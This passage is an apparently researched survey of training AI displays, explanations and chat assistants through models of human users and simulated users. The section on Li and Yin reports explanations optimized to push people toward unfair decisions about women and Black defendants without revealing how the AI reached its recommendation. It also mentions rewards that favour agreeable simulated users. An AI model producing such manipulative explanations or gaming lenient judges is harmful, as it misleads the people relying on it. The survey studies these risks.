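Cursor can learn from raw reactions because developers send it hundreds of millions of requests a day. A research group with a dozen volunteers has only a few hundred responses, too few to learn from directly, but it can fit a user model to them and train the upstream module through that model. Several groups have tried this on displays of scatterplots, faces, explanations and compressed images. In each case the person's response is the final decision or action, so there is no downstream module to train.

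### Man Composed with Machine

Hilgard and colleagues named their 2019 framework "Man Composed with Machine". Its upstream module is a network that turns a case $x$, such as a loan application, into a short list of numbers $m$. A fixed drawing routine turns those numbers into a picture, and a person looks at the picture and decides. For every past case, the researchers know the right answer $y$. Training then repeats four steps:

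1. Draw a sample of cases with the current parameters $\theta$ and collect people's decisions.
2. Fit a stand-in $\hat h$, a small neural network, to predict those decisions from $m$.
3. Freeze the stand-in, put it in the person's place, and adjust $\theta$ so that its predicted decisions come closer to the right answers.
4. Return to step 1 with the new displays.

The third step relies on the chain rule:

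$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat h}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat h}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss between the predicted decision and the right answer. The stand-in supplies the middle factor, which nobody can compute for a real person. It also helps that $m$ varies smoothly. A point in a scatterplot can move by a millimetre, whereas the repair service had no options between its drawing and its checklist.

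The stand-in can also simulate judgments of loans that no person has judged. In most rounds of the loan study, people judged only 200 loans, but the third step could use all 75,933 loans in the training set.

### Finding the right angle on a cloud of points

For their first study, Hilgard and colleagues made artificial clouds of 40 points in three dimensions. Each cloud looks like an X or an O from the right direction, but like noise from most others. The upstream module was a table of six numbers that set the viewing direction. Twelve computer science students labelled the resulting scatterplots, 15 per round for up to five rounds, and the module learned separately from each student. Average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth, and three quarters of the students reached 100%.

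Training the module to maximize a classifier's accuracy would not have done this. In one example, a machine classifier was fully accurate on the initial view, even though people could not make sense of that view.

Some of the gain could be from practice, even though nobody told the students the right answers, because no comparison group kept the same view for all five rounds. The views were also partly personal. For example, a student who associates an X with straight lines could train the module to find any view that puts many of the X's points on a line.

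Each round uses only fifteen responses, whereas the repair service needed 360 for a single training step. This method needs fewer responses because it has only six numbers to learn and because the stand-in is built to predict similar answers for similar plots. The stand-in divides the plot into a six-by-six grid and takes roughly the number of points in each square as its input, so it can also predict answers for plots that no student has labelled.

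### Faces that advise on loans

The second study used real loans that borrowers had repaid or defaulted on. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw the main facts about each loan next to a computer-generated face, and decided whether to approve it. The researchers told them the face belonged to an algorithmic assistant, not to the applicant. The upstream module controlled features such as happiness, trustworthiness, apparent age and direction of gaze. It initially assigned the faces arbitrarily. Training and evaluation used about 6,000 human decisions.

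| Who decided, and with what | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People with the loan data only | 57.5% |
| People with the data and the trained face | 69% |
| People with the data and a predicted probability | about 70% |
| The prediction model alone | 73% |

In the first round, people did worse with the arbitrary faces than with no advice, so they were evidently taking the faces into account. Six rounds of training turned the faces into useful advice. To check whether a face conveyed only a yes or no, the researchers swapped faces among loans for which the stand-in predicted the same decision. Accuracy fell, so the faces conveyed more than a yes or no.

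Still, a plain probability did slightly better, and the model that produced it was trained without human responses. Hilgard and colleagues didn't expect to beat it, because Mechanical Turk workers aren't loan experts and tend to copy whatever a machine predicts, so training the model for accuracy works well for them. The faces did have one advantage, in that 83% of the people who saw them reported relying on the data at least as much as on the advice, compared with 47% of those who saw a probability.

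### Doctors with private information

The method can help more when the person has information the model lacks. The third study simulated doctors judging emergency patients. A patient's true risk is the sum of three numbers: 1 for diabetes, 1 for cardiovascular disease, and 0 to 3 for how long treatment was delayed. A score above 3 counts as high risk. Only the doctor knows the delay. The model receives data on the two diseases and on the patient's race and income, which are correlated with the delay.

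An ordinary regression uses race and income as a substitute for the missing delay, and gives each a weight of about 1. This is sensible if the model decides alone, but not if a doctor always adds the delay to its score. For example, a patient with diabetes, no cardiovascular disease, a delay of 2, and race and income both coded as 1 has a true risk of 3. The regression's score is also about 3, so the doctor gets about 5, a false alarm. If the model leaves out race and income, its score is 1, and the doctor's total is the correct 3.

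| What the simulated doctor does with the delay | Ordinary regression | Advice trained through the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Always adds it | 0.674 | 1.0 |
| Adds it less often the more weight the model puts on race or income | 0.894 | 1.0 |
| The same, but with only a rough idea of the delay | 0.891 | 0.951 |
| Never adds it | 0.891 | 0.891 |

The figures are the accuracy of the final decision; the regression alone scores 0.890. The largest difference is in the top row, where advice from the less accurate model is more useful.

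The stand-in can't observe the delay either. During training it receives the right answer as an extra input, which reveals something about the delay, and uses it to estimate what the doctor will add. Its formula has the same general form as the rule the researchers gave the simulated doctors, so the perfect scores show what is possible when the stand-in has the right structure, but a formula is unlikely to fit real doctors so closely.

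### Why the stand-in needs refitting

A small example shows why the stand-in only has to be accurate near the current display. Suppose the share of right answers depends on a single number $m$ and equals $0.9 - 0.1(m-3)^2$, so the best display is at $m = 3$. The current display is at $m = 1$, where 50% of answers are right. A straight line fitted to responses near this point has a slope of 0.4. At $m = 1.5$ the line predicts 70%, close to the true 67.5%, but at $m = 4$ it predicts an impossible 170%.

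The line is accurate enough for a step from 1 to 1.5. At 1.5, the researchers collect new responses, fit a new line with a slope of 0.3, and take another step. If they kept following the old line, they would raise $m$ past 3 and eventually reach displays that nobody can read. Hilgard and colleagues limited this by tracking the stand-in's uncertainty as the displays changed and stopped adjusting the module if that uncertainty doubled. They also found that accuracy could improve even when the stand-in matched people's decisions rather poorly.

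The method assumes that people's habits are fixed, so the researchers recruited new workers for every round of the loan study to keep learning from affecting the data. (The students in the scatterplot study stayed for all five rounds.) But the share of workers who said they relied mainly on the data, or mainly on the advice, varied widely from round to round. If one round happens to attract more people who ignore the face, the refitted stand-in will reflect this as if the faces had caused it. Because every recruit was a beginner, the study also doesn't show how a loan officer would respond after using the faces for a month, and people who learn during training need other methods.

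### A good fit with the wrong slopes

Even near the current display, accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate slopes. Let $h(m)$ be the true share of right answers for a display $m$, and suppose the stand-in has a small ripple in it:

$$\hat h(m) = h(m) + \varepsilon \sin(m/\varepsilon^2)$$

The ripple changes no prediction by more than $\varepsilon$, but its slope is $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cos(m/\varepsilon^2)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, every prediction is within one percentage point of the truth, an error that a test on held-out responses would hardly detect, while the slope can be off by 100. If the true slope is 0.3, the stand-in's slope has the wrong sign at almost half of all values of $m$. Making the ripple smaller increases the slope error, which can reach 1,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

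The stand-ins used by Hilgard and colleagues probably had no such ripples, since they were tiny networks with few inputs. The danger grows with the number of inputs, which is over a hundred thousand for a photograph, because a slope can be wrong in more directions.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, in effect tested this on people. They used the gradients of an image-recognition network to compute small changes to animal photos that should make the network classify them as a different animal. They showed people the altered photos for a fifth of a second and asked what they saw. The changes were so small that random noise of the same size doesn't affect people's answers.

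With an ordinary network, the changes fooled the network but barely affected people. The researchers then used networks of the same design that had gone through *adversarial training*, or training on images altered to fool the network, which makes its output less sensitive to tiny changes. Alterations computed from the slopes of one such network changed about 90% of people's answers. When the alterations were aimed at a particular animal, people gave that answer 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. People still typically needed about twice as strong a change as the network did. So researchers can improve a stand-in's slopes, but this takes a training method that constrains how the output changes, and more accurate labels for ordinary images wouldn't be enough.

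Let $g$ be the gradient of the real loss and $\hat g$ the gradient computed through the stand-in. A small step of size $\eta$ against $\hat g$ changes the real loss by about $-\eta\, g\cdot\hat g$, so the loss falls as long as the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. This condition is lenient, but it covers only a step directly against $\hat g$. Shen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Updates Improve Decisions?*, proved that for any substitute objective, *every* direction that lowers the substitute loss also lowers the real one, to first order, only if the two gradients point the same way. Practical training takes steps based on small samples of data, which scatter around $\hat g$, so some steps will raise the real loss when the two gradients point in different directions.

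Shen also measured the angle in an experiment on training a language model. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.074, so they were about 86 degrees apart and the substitute was barely helpful. After deliberate corruption, the cosine was −0.605, and training on the substitute would have made the real results worse.

### Moving people's decisions in either direction

A fairly rough model of the viewer can still provide useful gradients. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied people who decide with the help of an AI recommendation and an explanation that scores how much each feature, such as age or occupation, counted for or against the recommendation. They collected decisions from 42 to 80 people for each of four tasks and fitted a two-layer network to them. It correctly predicted between 65% and 79%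 of decisions, depending on the task.

Then they started from random scores and adjusted them by gradient descent through the fitted network until it predicted the decision they wanted. For the helpful version, the target decision came from a statistical method that combines the person's own judgement with the AI's recommendation. In three of the four tasks, including the one with the 65% stand-in, new participants who saw these explanations made significantly more accurate decisions than people who saw standard explanations. In the fourth task, people were already right more than 80% of the time.

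Li and Yin also used the same procedure to try to push participants toward decisions that treated women as low earners or Black defendants as likely to reoffend. Participants' decisions became significantly less fair in three of the tasks. Participants rated the manipulated explanations as no less transparent or useful than the standard ones.

Neither version explains how the AI model reached its recommendation, because Li and Yin computed the scores without access to the model and required only that they add up to support its recommendation. A loss that depends only on the person's decision rewards any message that produces the desired decision, whether or not it is true. A developer who wants honest explanations has to add honesty as a separate requirement.

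### Using the predictions without the slopes

A team can avoid bad slopes by having the stand-in score complete messages, as Shu and colleagues did with their hints for spotting AI-written text. If every prediction is within 0.01 of the truth, the difference between two messages' scores is off by at most 0.02, however inaccurate the slopes are. This guarantee holds only for messages on which the stand-in is accurate, and training tends to produce messages that the stand-in scores too high. Shu and colleagues never refitted their stand-in, so they relied on a penalty for drifting from the original language model, which keeps the hints close to familiar ones.

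The stand-in's overall accuracy matters less here than how sensitive its predictions are to the hints. Training compares eight sets of hints for the same text, so a stand-in that only recognised difficult texts would score all eight alike and provide no training signal. Without the hints, the stand-in's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 60.8%, so a good part of its predictive power came from them.

Shu and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with decisions made by a language model in place of the human ones. The new stand-in fitted its data much more closely, with a prediction loss of 0.13 against 0.50. But the language model had been right 76.4% of the time, and people only 51.3%. With hints trained on this closer fit, real readers got 55.1% right, compared with 63.7% for hints trained on human decisions. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) also trains explanations on the judgements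 of language models to save the cost of human feedback, and warns that these may differ from people's. (Language models that play the user in a whole conversation raise further problems.)

Another option is to change the machine's parameters slightly, one at a time, and measure the effect on the person, much as Hamaguchi and colleagues do for people who adapt. In an experiment from *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025), a person and a machine jointly control a cost shown on a screen, and the machine reacts to the person's input according to a rule with four adjustable numbers. Each update takes one trial with the current rule and four more trials that each raise a different number slightly. The machine then updates the rule from the differences it observes. This method doesn't rely on a model of the person, so errors in such a model can't affect it, but here too the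 number of trials per update grows with the number of parameters.

### Compressing an image while keeping the decision

*Man Composed with Machine* requires the right answer for every training case. *Pragmatic Image Compression for Human-in-the-Loop Decision-Making* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2021) tries to avoid that requirement. Its method, PICO, compresses images so heavily that they no longer look like the originals, and aims only to have viewers act as they would have if they had seen the originals.

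The upstream module is the compressor, which receives an original image $x$ and produces a compressed image $m$. PICO trains it in four steps:

1. A coin flip determines whether the person sees the original or the compressed image, and the system records the response $r$.
2. A network called the *action discriminator* learns to estimate, from $x$ and $r$, the probability that the person saw the original.
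3. A second network, the *image discriminator*, learns to predict the action discriminator's estimate from $x$ and $m$, without the response.
4. The compressor changes its parameters to raise the image discriminator's estimate.

Suppose people answer "7" 99% of the time and "1" otherwise when they see an original image of a 7. When they see a randomly compressed version, they answer "7" 60% of the time and "1" 40%. The action discriminator then gives the answer "7" a score of $0.99/(0.99+0.60) \approx 0.62$, and the answer "1" a score of $0.01/(0.01+0.40) \approx 0.02$. The discriminator never receives the compressed image, so blurred backgrounds and changed handwriting affect the score only if they change the answer.

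The compressor can't learn from this score directly, because $m$ affects it only through the person. The image discriminator provides another path. It is in effect a learned user model that predicts how normal the person's response will be. It should give about 0.62 to a compressed image that everybody reads as a 7, and about 0.32 to one that splits people evenly. Its slopes carry the same risk as those of any other stand-in for the person.

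The published algorithm collects new responses after every update, but in the experiments a single batch of 1,000 responses to random compressions was enough because the compressor had few options. A separate generative model, trained beforehand without people, described each image by a set of features, which the researchers sorted into at most eight groups in most experiments. The compressor only chose which groups to send, and the generative model filled in the rest. There are just 70 ways to send four groups out of eight, so 1,000 random examples can cover them all, and no new kind of message appears later that the model of the viewer might misjudge.

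### Four tests of PICO

Reddy and colleagues tested PICO on handwritten digits, photos of cars, photos of faces and a racing game. In the digit, car and face tasks, people's responses to the compressed images matched the reference answers substantially more often at low file sizes than when the system chose the features at random. The files were also much smaller than the lowest-quality JPEGs. Compared with those JPEGs, agreement was higher for faces, about equal for digits and lower for cars.

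The compressor learned to keep the details that people needed for each task. When they judged whether a car cost less than $20,000, it kept the car's shape and sportiness and randomised the paint colour. When they judged whether the paint was dark or light, it kept the colour and changed the pose. For faces, it kept eyeglasses or hats, depending on which one people had to look for.

In the racing game, 12 people drove using a video feed compressed from 170 to 85 bits per frame. Each got further along the road with PICO than with randomly chosen features, and on average they did about as well as without compression. The training data came from a single pilot player, so one person's reactions were enough to train compression that worked for 12 others, at least for steering.

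The experiments didn't fully test the claim that PICO needs no knowledge of the task. In the digit and face experiments, the datasets' labels stood in for responses to the original images. For car prices, the researchers labelled Ferraris and similar makes as unaffordable and minivans as affordable. Only the paint survey and the racing game used real responses to uncompressed images.

This also undermines the coin flip, which is meant to ensure that any difference in responses comes from the compression. Suppose the dataset's labels count only eyeglasses as covering the eyes, while the people in the experiment also count hair. On a photo of someone with a long fringe, the answer "covered" would then look like a sign of compression, when it actually reflects a disagreement between the labelers and the participants. The compressor would learn to remove the fringe.

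A deeper limit of PICO is that it treats the person's ordinary response as the target, which is reasonable for compression but would be a poor goal for advice. If shoppers wrongly believe that an old sports car worth $12,000 must be expensive, PICO learns to preserve the features that mislead them. A compressed image that helped them guess the real price would get a lower score. Hilgard and colleagues' method can correct such mistakes because it is trained on the right answers, while PICO can at best leave people's judgments as accurate as they were.

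### Stand-ins built from theories of behaviour

All of these stand-ins learned from responses alone. Cognitive scientists have also written programs that simulate people from a theory of how they think. One simulates the eye movements of someone searching a drop-down menu, on the assumption that people search as efficiently as their limited vision and memory allow. Such a program can predict reactions to menus that nobody has seen. But it provides no gradients for training another model, and fitting it to one set of observations can take 700 hours of computing time.

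Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski (2022), in *Differentiable User Models*, trained a neural network to imitate the program. They simulated about 1,000 users with different abilities and habits, and the network learned to predict a new user's next actions from a few observed ones. After watching one search, it predicted 95.3% of eye movements correctly. Perfect knowledge of the simulated user would have given 97.0%, and a prediction based on the average user would have given 92.1%, so adapting to the individual added only 3.2 percentage points.

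In tests with simulated users, an assistant that used these predictions to suggest submenus cut the average search time from 4.8 to 2.6 seconds, or by 45.7%. Knowing the user's target in advance would have saved 46.0%. The network took about 8 milliseconds per suggestion, fast enough to keep up with a person. The assistant followed hand-written rules. Nobody used the network's slopes to train it, so these tests didn't measure whether the slopes are right.

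Later work has involved real people. Liao, Belo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*, trained a program on synthetic users to adjust interfaces, then applied it to a virtual-reality keyboard that people type on in mid-air. Training on synthetic users first is meant to reduce the number of trials each real user needs. *CoAX* (2026) tested a cognitive model of how people use explanations to predict an AI's output. The model matched people's individual decisions more closely than a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method or a small neural network did. The comparison somewhat favours the cognitive model, because the other methods trained on the AI's outputs and used people's answers only to tune their settings. They also had only ten examples per person, which is realistic but very little for a general-purpose network.

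If a theory is wrong, its value depends on how much real data there is. Hämäläinen and colleagues tested a faulty version of the menu program in which about 35% of eye movements went to random places. Adding its simulated users to the training data improved predictions if the researchers had observed fewer than about 200 users from the true population, and worsened them if they had observed more.

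## Chat assistants trained with simulated users

People who chat with an assistant respond many times, and each response depends on the conversation so far. Developers therefore usually build the stand-in for these people, called a *user simulator*, from a language model. Unlike most of the stand-ins for viewers of charts and faces, a user simulator passes no gradients back. It only writes the user's messages, and the assistant learns from a score for the resulting conversation. Cursor trains on live users to avoid simulation errors, but few groups have as many users.

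### What a reply is worth two turns later

When someone asks for a blog post about beekeeping, an assistant can write a draft at once or first ask who will read it. Judged as a single reply, the draft looks more helpful. But if it assumes the wrong readers, the person has to read it, explain the problem and wait for another draft. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that assistants rarely ask such questions because standard training scores each reply on its own.

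Their method, CollabLLM, scores a reply by what happens after it. Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $m$ a possible reply, $g$ the user's goal and $f$ the rest of the conversation. The *multiturn-aware reward* of the reply is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(f\mid h,m)}\big[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\big]$$

where $R^*$ is a score for the whole conversation. In words, the reply gets the average score of the conversations that could follow it. The training program estimates this average by letting the simulator and the assistant continue from the same point three times, for at most two more turns each, and taking the mean of the three scores.

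Composer's questions share one reward with the edits that follow them. CollabLLM instead simulates separate continuations of the conversation for the question and for the immediate draft, and uses them to score each reply. Apart from chance, the difference between the scores comes from the choice of reply.

With three futures each, chance still affects the comparison. Suppose asking first leads to a good post 80% of the time and drafting immediately does so 50% of the time. Asking first then wins about 65% of comparisons, ties 25% and loses 10%, so training has to average over many conversations to favor asking first.

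The two-turn window also introduces a bias, because a question that helps only after four turns gets no credit. Wu and colleagues tried windows of one, two and three turns on a document-writing task. Longer windows generally gave better results, and all three worked better than scoring the reply immediately. They chose two turns to limit computation.

The score for a conversation has three parts:

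$$R^* \approx S(\text{result}, g) \;-\; \min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1) \;+\; R_{\text{judge}}$$

The first part measures success at the task, such as whether code passes its tests or how closely a document matches a target article. The second is a penalty for length, and the third is a rating from 0 to 1 by another language model, for example of how engaging the assistant is. For documents, $\lambda$ is 0.0001, so 660 extra tokens add 0.066 to the penalty. That is also the average gap between the better and worse replies in the document training data, so the penalty is large enough to matter.

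In one CollabLLM example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The starting model immediately wrote code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. CollabLLM instead asked about the details. A judge of immediate helpfulness scored the code higher than the question. A reward based only on correctness gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With a two-turn window, the question scored much higher, because the simulated user answered it and the assistant then wrote the right function.

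### Two hundred writers

Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. They then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an assistant over at least eight exchanges. Each person got either CollabLLM, the original Llama model, or the original model with a prompt telling it to ask questions.

Compared with the starting model, CollabLLM cut the time people spent by 10.4% and raised the share of documents they rated very good from 39.3% to 56.9%. It also raised satisfaction by 17.6%, though the paper doesn't name the comparison for this figure. CollabLLM was 15.6% faster than the prompted model, which implies that the prompted model was about 6% slower than the starting model. Some people complained that the prompted model kept asking the same things. Asking more questions therefore doesn't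 save time unless the assistant has learned which ones are worth asking.

CollabLLM only partly learned when to ask for clarification. Wu and colleagues also tested it on clear and ambiguous questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the starting model. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%. One of the writers who used it complained about having to repeat information.

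The simulator may have encouraged this. It is prompted to make vague or incomplete demands early on, and asking such a user a question nearly always helps. The writers in the study were also told to share their notes gradually instead of pasting them all at once. This suits an assistant that asks questions, so someone who explains everything in the first message would probably benefit less.

### Changing only the simulator

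Every version of the model in CollabLLM's study trained with the same simulator, so the study doesn't show how much the choice of simulator matters. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) changed only the simulator.

The idea comes from a 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues of Overcooked, a cooperative video game set in a shared kitchen. Agents that train with copies of themselves can settle on conventions that only the copies follow, such as always passing on the same side, so they do worse when a person takes over the other role. Carroll and colleagues instead trained an agent with a model that imitated recorded human players, and this agent coordinated well with real people. A language model playing a user resembles such a copy, because it writes much as the assistant does.

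Suh and colleagues compared four simulators built on the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5. The simplest followed a role-playing prompt taken from CollabLLM. The second used the same prompt, but each conversation opened with a real person's message. The third added personas, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors. For the fourth, they *fine-tuned* the model (trained it further) on the users' side of about 269,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT's models. It also started from real opening messages.

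Each simulator received a short summary of what the user wanted, which the assistant, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, did not see. Conversations lasted at most five turns, and two judge models then rated each one for helpfulness from 0 to 10. The assistant learned from these ratings by a score-function method that used the average rating of five conversations with the same starting point as its baseline. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

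In the main test, 283 people did the same kinds of writing tasks as in CollabLLM's study. At every turn, they saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose one and continued from it.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with simple role-play, against the starting model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the starting model | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
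| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against simple role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

So training on 100,000 conversations with the role-playing simulator produced no improvement that people noticed. People who preferred the other trained assistant often called it more personal and attentive to context, while some who rejected it found its responses too long or too literary.

The human study included only the two extremes. These differ in more than fine-tuning, because the simple role-player also wrote its own opening messages. A second test, on WildBench, separates the effect of fine-tuning from that of the opening messages. WildBench is a set of 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist of about 11 requirements for the last reply. Other models judge whether the assistant's reply meets them.

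| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.1% | – |
| Simple role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| The same, with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The first and last simulators are 7.9 points apart. Real opening messages account for 3.0 of those points, personas for 1.1, and the switch to a fine-tuned simulator for the remaining 3.8. A team that has some human messages but can't train a simulator could therefore get a good part of the benefit by starting its conversations with those messages.

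The fine-tuned simulator helped most where success depends on what the user wants. Compared with simple role-play, it raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, by having it write single replies to real conversations from WildChat. On WildBench, it beat every assistant trained with role-play, winning between 57% and 63% of comparisons, and about tied with the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. This suggests that training with a poor simulator can be worse than training without one. However, the method has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests single replies to fixed conversations. In live conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored slightly higher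 every time.

### Larger simulators and unfamiliar ones

Suh and colleagues count no gain from using newer models for the persona-based role-player. With Qwen3 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters playing the user, the resulting assistants won 60.0% and 63.3% of comparisons with the starting model, against 61.3% before, although the assistant from the larger Qwen3 model narrowly beat the one from the smaller (53.3%, plus or minus 2.7). With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the win rates were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Nearly all of that improvement came from the last step, so it's too early to call it a steady trend. Suh and colleagues plausibly suggest that a larger role-player writes more fluently without being more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model imitates the human messages in its data more closely.

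They then paired each trained assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. The figures are the judges' average scores, rescaled to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Starting model | Trained with simple role-play | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another simulator, fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

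The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-player, but the one trained on role-play falls about ten points behind when tested with the fine-tuned simulators. In a related test of the role-player with real opening messages, the gap widened as conversations went on, presumably because each unfamiliar message led to a situation even further from anything in the training. Earlier projects often tested an assistant with the same simulator that had trained it, which would have missed the problem.

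Testing an assistant with a different user simulator is still an incomplete check. The assistant trained on simple role-play scored 12 points above the starting model with unfamiliar simulated users, but real people liked the two equally. The judges in the simulated test were the same two models that had supplied the training reward, so some of the 12 points probably come from habits that only those judges score highly.

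### Why CollabLLM gained anyway

Suh and colleagues borrowed CollabLLM's role-playing prompt and most of its study design, and found no benefit from role-play. Wu and colleagues did find one. Several other things differed between the two studies:

| | CollabLLM | Suh and colleagues, simple role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Simulator | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
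| Training tasks | Documents, code, mathematics | Any topic in WildChat |
| Reward | Task success, length penalty, judge's rating | Judges' rating of helpfulness |
| What earns the reward | Each reply, by its simulated futures | The conversation as a whole |
| How people compared assistants | Ratings of one assistant over eight or more exchanges | A choice between two replies at every turn |

The reward may be the most important difference. CollabLLM rewarded final documents that resembled the target article, however agreeable the simulated user was. Suh and colleagues' reward depended entirely on how judges rated the conversation. They note that judges give higher scores when simulated users are cooperative, so an assistant could score well with such users without becoming more useful. CollabLLM also tested almost the same helpfulness rating, but only as a baseline for single replies, and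 it did worse than the look-ahead reward.

Some of CollabLLM's gain may come from imitating GPT-4o rather than from simulated users. Its first stage of training used conversations in which GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the assistant's replies. The simulator and the reward selected among those replies, but imitating GPT-4o could improve a small model regardless of how the replies were selected.

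The two methods of comparison also favour different behaviour. When a draft and a question appear side by side, many people will pick the draft, even if the question would have saved them time later. People who spend eight exchanges with one assistant can notice the time saved. An assistant like CollabLLM might therefore have done less well in Suh and colleagues' study.

The results are compatible. Training with a role-played user and a helpfulness rating produced no improvement that people noticed, while training with a role-played user and a check on the finished work, plus some help from GPT-4o, produced some improvement. Neither paper ran the obvious next experiment, which would combine CollabLLM's reward with a simulator fine-tuned on human messages and test the result on people.

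### Simulated customers who are too easy

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how simulated users differ from real ones when an agent has a job to complete, which neither of the studies above did. It used τ-bench, a standard test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop, and a language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

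They summarise the comparison in the *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI}=\tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100\,(1-\text{ECE})+100\,(1-\text{MAE})\big)$$

The four $D$ terms cover the customers' style, how they give information, how they ask for or express clarity, and how they react to errors. ECE is the difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. MAE is the average difference between their ratings of the agent afterwards. Each $D$ is an average over several habits, and a habit that occurs at rate $M$ in the simulator and $H$ in people scores

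$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of only 6.7.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, whereas separate groups of people scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared them with each other. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

| Share of messages that… | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
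|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a person identified himself with just a name and a postcode, had to try again after an error, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number and how it wanted the refund, and finished in three. When an agent retrieved the wrong booking, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested an alternative. Simulated customers also tend to give too much information at the start and rarely accuse the agent of anything. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with the most helpful simulators.

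Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale, and its ratings of overall performance were higher by 18%, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

Checking the shop's or airline's database doesn't solve the problem, even though the check involves no opinions. People judged the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. Some of the disagreement comes from cases where the agent correctly refused a request that broke the company's rules, and some may come from known faults in the benchmark.

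These measurements have limits too. The people were also playing a role, with no lost luggage or money at stake, so real customers could be angrier still. The $D$ terms are rough measures that count words and patterns. They mostly compare averages over many conversations, so a simulator whose customers all behave like the average person could score well on them.

A simulator's errors harm training when they affect one reply more than another. If the simulator adds the same bonus to every reply's reward, the baseline cancels it. Take the writer for whom a question raises the chance of a good post from 50% to 80%. If a simulated writer supplies every detail in the first message, the chance is 80% with or without the question. The question then uses tokens without improving the post, so training removes it, and real users, who leave details out, get worse posts. A simulator that withholds too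 much has the opposite effect, which may have happened with CollabLLM.

### A good chat user and a poor airline customer

UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat, had one of the lowest scores in Zhou and colleagues' study, 62.0. GPT-4o, with no such training, scored 71.2. Yet Suh and colleagues followed UserLM's recipe for their best simulator.

Much of the difference comes from the task. A τ-bench customer has a name, an order history and a list of conditions, and must stick to them throughout the conversation. UserLM learned to continue a casual chat from a short summary of what the user wants. When playing an airline or shop customer, it sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Its messages averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 in messages from people, and it sounded certain ten times as often as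 people did. Reacting to errors probably depends less on following a long brief, and UserLM scored 80.0 on it, compared with 72.4 for GPT-4o.

Suh and colleagues expected their own simulator to struggle on τ-bench for the same reason. Size is a less likely explanation, because their 7-billion-parameter simulator, slightly smaller than UserLM, still produced a good chat assistant. The agent also succeeded less often with UserLM than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to UserLM's failure to follow its instructions, although it could look like a sign of realistic, difficult customers.

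A simulator that resembles people more closely is not necessarily more useful for training. Suh and colleagues scored their simulators on nine measures of resemblance. Some measures, such as message length and whether the user ends the conversation at the right moment, ranked the simulators in roughly the same order as the assistants trained with them. Others, such as capitalisation and word length, had no clear relation to how the assistants ranked. Zhou and colleagues used simulators to test an agent, not to train one, so nobody knows yet whether a higher User-Sim Index leads to a better-trained agent.

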